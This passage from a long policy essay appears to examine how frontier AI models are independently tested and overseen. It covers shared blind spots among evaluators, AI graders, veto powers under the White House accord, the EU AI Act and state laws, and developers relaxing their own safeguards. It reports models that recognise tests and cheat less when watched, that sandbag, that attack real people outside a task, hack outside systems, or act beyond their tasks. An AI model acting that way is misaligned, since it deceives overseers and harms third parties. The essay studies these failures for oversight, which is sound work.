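Testers and developers also tend to worry about the same dangers, chiefly biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates research or escapes control. METR says it prototyped a method in which a developer strengthens its safeguards as tests show that its models can do more, and many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. When METR reviews such a policy, it is partly reviewing its own ideas. The shared list of dangers is sensible, but testers are unlikely to look for a danger that nobody has listed. Few people would have thought to test for anything like the message board that OpenAI's agents created.

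AI models now grade many of the tests, because people cannot read all the transcripts. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes Anthropic's description of one such check. Researchers drew 1,000 test transcripts at random from several versions of the model and asked another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, to look for problems such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A researcher then reviewed every transcript that Sonnet scored above zero for sandbagging or at least 3 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. The researchers found no explicit sandbagging.

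Under this procedure, a transcript that Sonnet wrongly passed would not have reached the human reviewer. An outside evaluator using the same grader would probably pass it too, and switching to another company's model might not help much, because different language models make many of the same mistakes. METR had AI agents do much of its analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts.

Tools that examine a model's internals can have a similar weakness. *Alignment and Control* (2026) discusses research by Fornasiere and colleagues on oracles, which are AI models trained to report on another model's internal workings. An oracle works best when the tester can build it from an earlier version of the model that lacks the bad behaviour. If the behaviour emerged during the model's initial training, no such version exists, and the oracle is more likely to miss it. Testers save money by using one oracle on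 many related models, but every audit that relies on it then has the same weakness.

AI can both write and grade tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cheap AI programming has led people to experiment again with many versions of one program. An evaluator can just as easily ask a model for a thousand test scenarios. Because they would all come from the same model, these scenarios could have more in common than the work of 27 students, even if they look varied.

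### Models that recognise a test

Even if a developer, AISI and METR shared no staff, money or tools, they would still be testing the same model. If the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, which is called evaluation awareness, all three will get the same falsely reassuring result. Changing who owns the test doesn't remove this common cause of error, because it is inside the model itself.

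In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI report from December 2, 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

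The 96% figure shows only that the possibility of a test came up in almost every run of that evaluation, not that Mythos 5.2 decided it was in a test or that the thought changed what it did. It would also help to know how often the model has this thought during ordinary work. At 90%, the thought would hardly distinguish tests from real tasks, but at 2%, it would suggest that the model was very good at telling them apart.

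Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to showing how awareness of a test affects behaviour. A grader reviews readings of the model's internal state and judges whether that awareness shaped a concrete choice. The grader judged that it had in 43% of automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

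A small experiment suggests that the effect could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is very tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and Fable 5.2 still cheated on a more ordinary coding task. But if the effect is real, several independent testers whose set-ups revealed that the model was being tested could all have reported a rate near 7%, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

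Testing models from a different country or company doesn't avoid the problem. Chow (June 2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative when the model may have recognised the test, though good behaviour then deserves less weight. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the AISI incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.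 The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Making testers differ on purpose

Knight and Leveson did not conclude that redundancy is useless. They pointed out that hardware engineers don't rely on chance to make their designs different. The engineers look for causes that could disable several components at once, and then change the designs to remove those causes or make them less likely. The people who commission AI tests could do the same in several ways:

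- They could give teams different evidence. One team might read records of the model's ordinary work inside the company while another attacks the model and a third examines its internals.
- They could ask one team to write its own list of dangers before reading the developer's safety policy.
- They could use graders built on different companies' models, and have people read a random sample of the transcripts that every grader passed.
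- They could recruit some testers from other fields, such as fraud investigation, much as CAISI drew on ordinary software security for its test of ChatGPT Agent.
- They could keep some tests private, so that neither developers nor models learn what they look like.

They would also need to check whether these differences matter, and could do so by planting faults. Suppose researchers build 100 models with known problems and each of two teams finds 80 of them. If the teams' mistakes were independent, both would miss about four of the same problems. If both miss the same 15, the second team has found only five of the 20 problems the first team missed, and the money might be better spent on a different kind of team.

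Anthropic tried a small version of this in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. The result is only suggestive because it comes from one planted fault and four teams, but it supports giving testers different kinds of access instead of just hiring more of them. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, so a low overlap would not guarantee independence.

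Diversity has drawbacks when experts are scarce, and some tools are better shared. Six groups that each build their own sealed test environment would probably make more dangerous mistakes than six groups using one that specialists have attacked and repaired. Differences would be most useful in the tests run inside the environment and in the graders that judge the results.

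## Can an outside party stop a release or a training run?

Several independent teams could agree that a model is dangerous, and its developer could still release it. An outsider's authority to prevent this can take four forms, from weakest to strongest:

- advising, such as telling the developer privately that a filter is too weak
- publishing the finding, so that customers, investors and politicians can put pressure on the developer
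- withholding something the developer needs, such as computing power, insurance cover or a certificate
- forbidding the release or the training run, with a legal penalty for disobedience

Developers can easily ignore advice, even from their own staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Albert Ziegler leads AI work at the security company XBOW, which tests unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He says his team has no veto but can make sure the developer knows about a risk when it decides, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. A written warning also makes it harder for a developer that ignores it to claim in court that it didn't know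 about the risk.

| Party | Strongest authority today | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Publishing | Needs the developer's consent to test unreleased models |
| CAISI | Advising | Has stopped publishing its research |
| Embedded evaluators | Publishing | Developers can ask for redactions, and some terms bar certain results |
| Auditors | Withholding a favourable report | No US law makes a release depend on the report |
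| Cloud companies | Withholding computing power | Some own part of the developer |
| Insurers | Withholding cover | Developers can operate without it |
| Operators of outside filters | Withholding approval of an answer | The developer can usually send requests around the filter |
| DNA suppliers | Withholding DNA from a suspicious buyer | Has no effect on the model |
| EU AI Office | Forbidding release in the EU | Does not extend to most research before release |
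| California and New York | Requiring disclosure | Cannot refuse a release in advance |

The White House is hard to place in the table. Its decisions about who may use certain new models come close to forbidding their release, but no published safety standard governs those decisions.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign.

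Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems or otherwise getting into them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
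3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The external auditor is the only party from outside the company, and the accord gives it no power to stop anything. The board committee holds the power to insist on repairs, and its members owe their duties to the company.

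The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

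In July the administration had been considering a stronger arrangement. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes plans for an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry. The plan was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers must join and pay for. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI regulator with similar powers could have forbidden a release.

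The September accord had no deadlines. On December 3 the six companies agreed on deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026, and will have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

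None of the dates is a deadline for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract on December 31, schedule the audit for 2028 and still keep its promise. Even a limited AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months, so most board committees that meet in January will probably have no completed audit to read and will have to rely on the company's own team.

The task force's first action came after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A company that wants government contracts or export licences may well comply, but the accord itself contains no penalty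 for one that doesn't.

### What the law already allows

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country almost immediately. OpenAI restored service about four weeks later, after adding age checks and clearer privacy information. The order concerned privacy rather than catastrophic risk, but it shows that a regulator with legal power can get a quick response from a foreign developer.

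The EU's AI Act now provides powers aimed at the models themselves. Developers' duties under the Act began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can:

- demand documents and information from the developer
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code
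- request that the developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher

The Act uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It can also negotiate with the developer and make the resulting promises binding. The EU's courts can review its fines. No fine, restriction or recall of a frontier model seems to have followed in the first four months, but that is too short a time to judge, since a case begins with requests for information and an evaluation.

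The AI Office has much less power over training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU's computing threshold, which may happen during training. But the Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the AI Office could know about a dangerous run and have no clear power to stop it. It probably could not have halted the OpenAI run behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release those models.

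California and New York rely on disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states require developers to publish summaries of their tests, a safety framework, and system cards for frontier models. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. California requires incident reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger to life.

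Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires the state to approve a model before its release. The penalties are also small for a frontier developer. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU could fine a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue up to $1.5 billion.

Lawmakers in California and New York had tried to go further. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act in 2025, but later amendments removed it. Under both bans, the developer would still have made the first judgement about risk.

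The disclosure laws can still help someone else stop a release. A court or regulator can compare a company's conduct with the promises in its published framework. An incident report can prompt an investigation, though the harm may already have happened by the time the report arrives. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere.

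### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Since at least June 2026, Amodei has argued that governments should have the power to block models. Anthropic's framework from that month would also require developers to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. A rating and assignment system would prevent developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Illinois's audit law does not protect against this.

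Amodei's latest proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), also covers training. It outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block training that it considered too risky. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

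Blocking a training run is technically harder than blocking a release because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers create AI above a specified level of capability. A regulator would have to predict the model's capability from the planned computing power and earlier models, then test the unfinished model at intervals. Cloud providers could supply the computing records and carry out a stop order, but the regulator would need its own access to the unfinished model.

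Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that a leading company would shape the rules to protect itself from competition. His suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic is a leading company and a smaller rival could find the rules harder to afford. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the head of a company that is winning the race decide how to slow it.

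Parts of the proposal fit the charge poorly. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free to demand more. Amodei also says compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking shelter from competitors would more likely ask for one weak national rule and legal immunity. A waiting period after each big advance would also hurt the leading developer at least as much as its rivals.

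Karpf's objection is harder to dismiss, and it supports giving the decision to a public authority. Developers know the most about how such a rule would work and will want to help write it. Legislators could use that knowledge but set the thresholds themselves, with advice from people who have no stake in the result.

### Evaluators and bank supervisors

Bank supervisors have much more power than the embedded evaluators Amodei compared to them in September. According to 凤凰网, Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school and an expert on bank supervision, said that examiners at a large bank can see internal systems and talk to employees, much as Amodei's evaluators would. Bank examiners can also order the bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or force changes in management, and in extreme cases the government can close the bank.

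These powers come from statute, so a bank cannot cancel them when it dislikes a finding. It can't choose its examiners or narrow their assignment either. An AI developer can currently do all three with its evaluators. Hill thought that if the companies chose the evaluators, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions, the result would look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic can already set up.

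The difference in how embedded evaluators and bank examiners are paid is smaller than it seems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets nearly all its money from fees the banks pay. The fees give a bank little influence because it must pay them whatever the examiners find. Embedded evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, who must keep most of their findings confidential. METR could at least tell the public what it thought of Anthropic's risks.

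Supervisors don't always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems. Bank regulators have since set a higher threshold for criticising banks, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants them to reverse this because of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

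Banks have sometimes managed to choose their supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed the legal form of its bank, which put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency with a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the agency. An AI law that let developers choose between regulators would encourage the same behaviour.

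The bank comparison is therefore a good argument for giving evaluators' findings legal force, though it does not accurately describe what Anthropic and OpenAI have offered. An evaluator such as METR could report to a public authority with the power to order a stop, so it would not need that power itself.

### Whether anyone should have a veto

A veto would sometimes stop safe models. Suppose a regulator reviews 50 models a year, of which two are too dangerous to release. If its tests catch 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones, it will stop about two dangerous models and five safe ones, so most of its orders would be mistakes. The orders might still be worthwhile if each mistake delayed a safe model by a few weeks and each dangerous release could kill many people, but a permanent ban based on one test would be hard to defend.

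Drug regulation offers evidence for and against letting an outside party block a release. In 1960 an American drug could go on sale 60 days after its maker applied, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application for thalidomide incomplete, which kept the drug off the American market. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve new drugs before they could be sold. The number of new drugs then fell by more than half, and in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman attributed most of the decline to the law. People notice the victims of a bad drug more easily than the patients who went without a good one, so a regulator that fears blame may become too cautious.

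Delay costs a developer money, though less than a disaster might. A training run on 20,000 rented chips, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, costs about $1 million a day, so a 60-day stop that left all the chips idle would cost about $58 million. The developer could reduce this by using the chips for other work, and could later resume training from a saved copy of the model. Losing two months to a competitor might cost far more, which is a reason to apply the same rule to every frontier developer. Delay could also harm the public, for example if the model would have helped defenders find security flaws before attackers did.

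Wrongly letting a developer proceed can be harder to undo than wrongly stopping it. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. A veto is most valuable before a developer releases a model's weights or gives a powerful new model wide access to its internal systems.

Politicians could also misuse a veto. Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon show that a government may want to punish a developer for reasons unrelated to safety, and an administration eager to beat China might approve a dangerous model from a company it liked. A law could limit this by requiring the regulator to publish the threshold for a veto in advance, as far as security allowed, and to give written reasons, and by giving developers a quick appeal to a court. It could also limit the regulator's first order to a short hold and require a second team to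 repeat the test before any extension. The court would probably defer to the government on classified evidence, so these protections would be weakest for tests of cyber and weapons risks.

A country with strict rules may also lose access to new models. British ministers use this argument against compulsory testing, and it has some basis. In 2024 Meta cited regulatory uncertainty when it withheld from the EU an open model that could handle images. But a rule about sales applies to foreign developers that want to sell in the country, and the EU's market is large enough that most frontier developers accept its rules.

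A rule about training applies only where the data centres are, so Britain could do little about a run in Texas. The United States could stop that run directly, and a developer would find it hard to move abroad to avoid this. It would need new data centres and enough skilled staff willing to move, and American export controls could still restrict its supply of chips.

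## Do developers relax their own safeguards when outsiders add theirs?

A developer that knows a government institute will test its next model might spend less on its own tests. Safety engineers call this risk compensation, which means taking less care because another protection is in place. If the developer cuts its own testing enough, the public gains nothing from the institute's tests, even if the institute has secure funding and the legal power to block a release.

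### The break-even rule

Suppose a developer's filter misses 1% of dangerous requests, and an outside filter misses half of those that reach it. Together they let through 0.5%. If the developer then loosens its own filter until it misses 2%, the total is back to 1%.

If the outside layer misses a fraction *r* of what reaches it, its benefit disappears once the developer's own miss rate rises by a factor of 1/*r*. For an outside layer that misses a tenth, that means a tenfold rise. This isn't always possible, because a miss rate can't exceed 100%. If a developer's filter already missed 20%, the developer could remove it entirely and the outside layer would still let through only 10%.

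The rule assumes *r* is fixed, but *r* may change. Failures common to both layers make *r* higher than separate tests of the outside layer would suggest. Engineers sometimes model these as a fixed share of all failures (the beta-factor model). But the extra requests that get past a looser developer filter are probably easier to catch, so *r* may fall somewhat as the developer relaxes its safeguards.

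### How far a developer would relax

A simple model shows how much a developer would gain by relaxing. Let *m* be the developer's own miss rate and *L* the loss it would bear if every dangerous request succeeded. The developer chooses *m* to minimise

cost of care + *r* × *m* × *L*

Assume first that care costs *k*/*m*, where *k* is a constant, so that halving the miss rate doubles the bill. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

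−*k*/*m*² + *rL* = 0, which gives *m* = √(*k*/*rL*) and a total risk of *rm* = √(*rk*/*L*)

Total risk therefore falls only in proportion to the square root of *r*. An outside layer with *r* = 0.5 reduces it by 29% instead of 50%.

For example, let *k* be $1 million and *L* $10 billion. Without an outside layer, the developer spends $100 million on care and misses 1% of dangerous requests. With an outside layer that misses half of the dangerous requests reaching it, the developer cuts its spending to $71 million and misses 1.41%, so 0.71% of dangerous requests get past both layers. The public receives a little over half of the expected benefit, and the developer takes the rest as savings.

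If care instead costs *k* × ln(1/*m*), every halving of the miss rate costs the same amount. The condition becomes −*k*/*m* + *rL* = 0, which gives *m* = *k*/(*rL*) and a total risk of *k*/*L*, so the outside layer has no effect on the total. The developer keeps halving its miss rate until the next halving isn't worth the money, so if an outsider supplies one for free, the developer makes one fewer. When care costs *k*/*m*, the savings shrink as the filter gets looser, so the developer stops relaxing sooner.

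Under either assumption, the developer would let everything through if the outside layer's miss rate were *k*/*L* or lower. Total risk would then equal *r*. Because the developer's own miss rate would already be 100%, it couldn't rise to offset further improvements in the outside layer, and any further drop in *r* would lower total risk by the same amount.

Nobody has measured which cost curve fits a frontier developer. In the model, though, *L* matters as much as *r*. If passing an outside test halved the developer's liability, an outside layer with *r* = 0.5 would leave total risk unchanged under the first assumption and double it under the second. If the same layer instead doubled *L* by making failures more visible, total risk would fall by half under both.

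### Drivers and seat belts

The best-known claim of a complete offset comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. In the 1960s the US government began requiring seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features in cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them, but in 1975 Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths at all. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) recounts that deaths fell among car occupants but rose among pedestrians and motorcyclists, and that Peltzman tentatively blamed more "intense" driving. Critics replied that he had used unsuitable measures, and that accounting separately for cars and motorcycles showed the rules had saved lives.

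Later research has mostly found a small offset or none. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence of riskier driving. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019. Where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, deaths among vehicle occupants fell by 5% to 9%. Most of their analyses showed no change in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but several that gave more weight to populous states showed an increase after a state toughened a weaker law.

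These studies don't directly refute Peltzman's estimate, because they examined laws about wearing belts and he examined rules about what manufacturers had to install. But they are evidence against assuming that people usually cancel out a protection. People don't usually seem to cancel out other precautions either. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the covid pandemic, describes the compensation as "at best partial".

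Racing drivers may be a better comparison for a frontier developer than commuters are, because they gain more from taking risks. According to the Fraser Institute, a 2010 study of NASCAR by Pope and Tollison found that after the organisers required a head-and-neck restraint, serious injuries almost disappeared but the number of accidents per race rose. A developer trying to launch before its rivals has a similar reason to use up its safety margin. If Peltzman was right, people outside the car bore the harm from motorists' extra speed, much as the public would bear the harm from a developer's haste.

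### Sagan's warning about extra guards

Organisations can relax even when nobody wants to take more risk. After September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons. Each new guard might be working for the terrorists. Guards who know that others are also on watch may be less careful, which Sagan calls social shirking. And managers who feel safer may take on more dangerous work.

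Adding an outside evaluator could cause the same kind of shirking inside a developer, with each team expecting the other to find the fault. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), an essay by the design researcher Don Norman, gives a possible example. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because of switches installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman guesses that having so many reviewers was part of the problem.

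Sagan illustrated shirking with an example in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, two guards would stop 84% of attacks, five would stop 56%, and six would stop none. The security researcher Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on how much each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness. If the reduction is 5% of their current level, five guards would stop about 99% of attacks. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed how strong the effect was.

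*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's ideas and found that shirking wasted guards but did not by itself make security worse. Infiltration did make it worse, and shirking then added to the damage. The finding about shirking alone follows partly from the assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%. By the paper's figures, a force with 20% more guards than it needs is 16% weaker than one of the right size, while a force with twice as many as it needs is 10% stronger. A small outside layer could therefore do more harm than a large one if its mere presence made the developer's staff relax.

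### What developers have done so far

No published study seems to measure whether frontier developers reduce their own safeguards when outsiders add some. The closest work is theoretical. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a business that adapts it for customers. The two share the revenue, and each can pay to make the product safer.

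Suppose a developer and a business contribute to the same AI product. Each unit of safety brings in two units of revenue, which they split equally, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, for a total of 1. Now suppose a regulator requires the business, but not the developer, to make sure the final product reaches 0.9. If the developer adds nothing, the business must supply the full 0.9. The developer then earns 0.9, compared with 0.75 if it kept adding 0.5, so it stops. Total safety falls from 1 to 0.9 because of the rule. If the regulator also requires 0.5 from the developer, the total returns to 1.

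The risk that developers relax their own safeguards is plausible wherever they leave filtering to cloud platforms or customers. These outside filters are well documented, but the claim that a developer trains its model less carefully because of them is only an inference. Some businesses may want a second filter they can adjust.

Another theoretical argument concerns AI agents whose mistakes the system can undo. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) warns that easy recovery may tempt developers to let an agent act when it is less sure what the user wants. The developer would get a smoother product, but others would bear the consequences of the extra errors. The paper offers no data on how often this happens.

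There is better evidence that an outside result can serve as permission to release a model. In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited the preview of its new GPT-5.6 model to about 20 vetted partners. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In July, after weeks of government testing, the Commerce Department cleared the model for wide release, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026). The government's review slowed the release, and nothing public indicates that it led OpenAI to do less testing of its own. But if clearance becomes routine, a developer might start to focus its safety work on whatever the government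 tests.

At least one developer has reportedly shortened its internal tests, though apparently for reasons unrelated to outside safeguards. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving both its staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. If the sources were right, this was a common-cause failure rather than risk compensation, because competition shortened both the internal and the outside tests.

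Developers can also skip the outside layer. Anthropic bypassed AISI for the first time in September, with Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). This points to a further danger when a developer has come to rely on an optional check, though it doesn't suggest that Anthropic was relying on AISI to do its testing. In the earlier example, the developer relaxed its filter from a 1% to a 1.41% miss rate. If the outside layer then vanished, the public would face 41% more risk than if that layer had never existed, at least until the developer tightened its filter again.

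Researchers could measure the effect by recording the miss rate of a developer's own safeguards, and the staff time it spends on tests, before and after an outsider adds a safeguard. They would need to test the developer's safeguards separately, as AISI did when OpenAI let it switch off individual protections. Comparing models that did and did not go to an outside tester would be less reliable, because developers probably send out the models that worry them most.

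### When scrutiny makes developers more careful

Outside scrutiny can also make companies more careful. Anthropic discovered its January incident while assembling material for METR, and OpenAI retrained some classifiers after AISI broke through them. In Gujarat, the worst polluters cut their emissions once their auditors began to report honestly. The two AI cases show that developers respond to scrutiny, but they don't show whether expecting it had made them more careful beforehand.

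Bunn gives a reason outside support might raise effort. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. They would be more likely to stay and fight if they had enough colleagues to win. Safety staff who expect executives to ignore them may similarly give up, and an evaluator who can take the staff's findings to the board would give them a reason to keep looking for problems.

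Whether a developer relaxes its own safeguards when outsiders add theirs probably depends on three conditions. The first is whether outsiders can see how well the developer's safeguards work by themselves. If they see only the combined result, the developer has less reason to maintain its own. The second is liability, because a developer that still pays for accidents after an outside test has a reason to prevent them. The third is whether a good result on the outside test counts as a pass. If it does, the developer gains little from extra care, but if the result is one piece of evidence among several, a developer that misses an obvious fault still looks careless.

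### Keeping the developer's own layer in place

A regulator could limit relaxation directly by setting a minimum standard for the developer's own filter, such as missing no more than 1% of a set of test attacks with the outside filter switched off. In the earlier example, an outside layer that misses half would then deliver the full 50% reduction. The regulator would have to set the standard at least as strict as current practice and raise it as attacks improve, or the developer could relax its filter without breaking the rule.

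Enforcing the minimum would require unannounced checks. Bunn notes that guards at nuclear facilities know when a mock attack is a test, so the tests are less likely to reveal shirking. An evaluator could send test prompts through ordinary customer accounts on any day, if the law or a contract allowed it. An embedded team with standing access could examine internal records from a randomly chosen week.

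Checks deter developers from relaxing their safeguards only if the penalty is large enough. By relaxing from 1% to 1.41%, the developer in the example saves $29 million on care and adds about $21 million in expected losses, for a net gain of nearly $9 million. With a one in four chance of a check, the penalty would have to exceed about $34 million to make relaxing unprofitable, but the Illinois act caps fines at $3 million.

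Outsiders could also count near misses. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes lowering an agent's reputation score each time the system has to undo one of the agent's mistakes. The operator of an outside filter could likewise publish the number of dangerous requests that its filter caught and the developer's missed. A rising number would be an early sign that the developer had relaxed its safeguards, though it could also mean that attackers had become more active.

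Outside approval should not remove the developer's liability. Insurers deal with moral hazard in a similar way when they leave the customer to pay the first part of any loss. California's final law on verification bodies keeps developers liable, whereas the 2025 bill offered them legal protection. Without that protection, fewer developers may volunteer for an audit, but a legislature can solve this by making audits compulsory, as Illinois has done.
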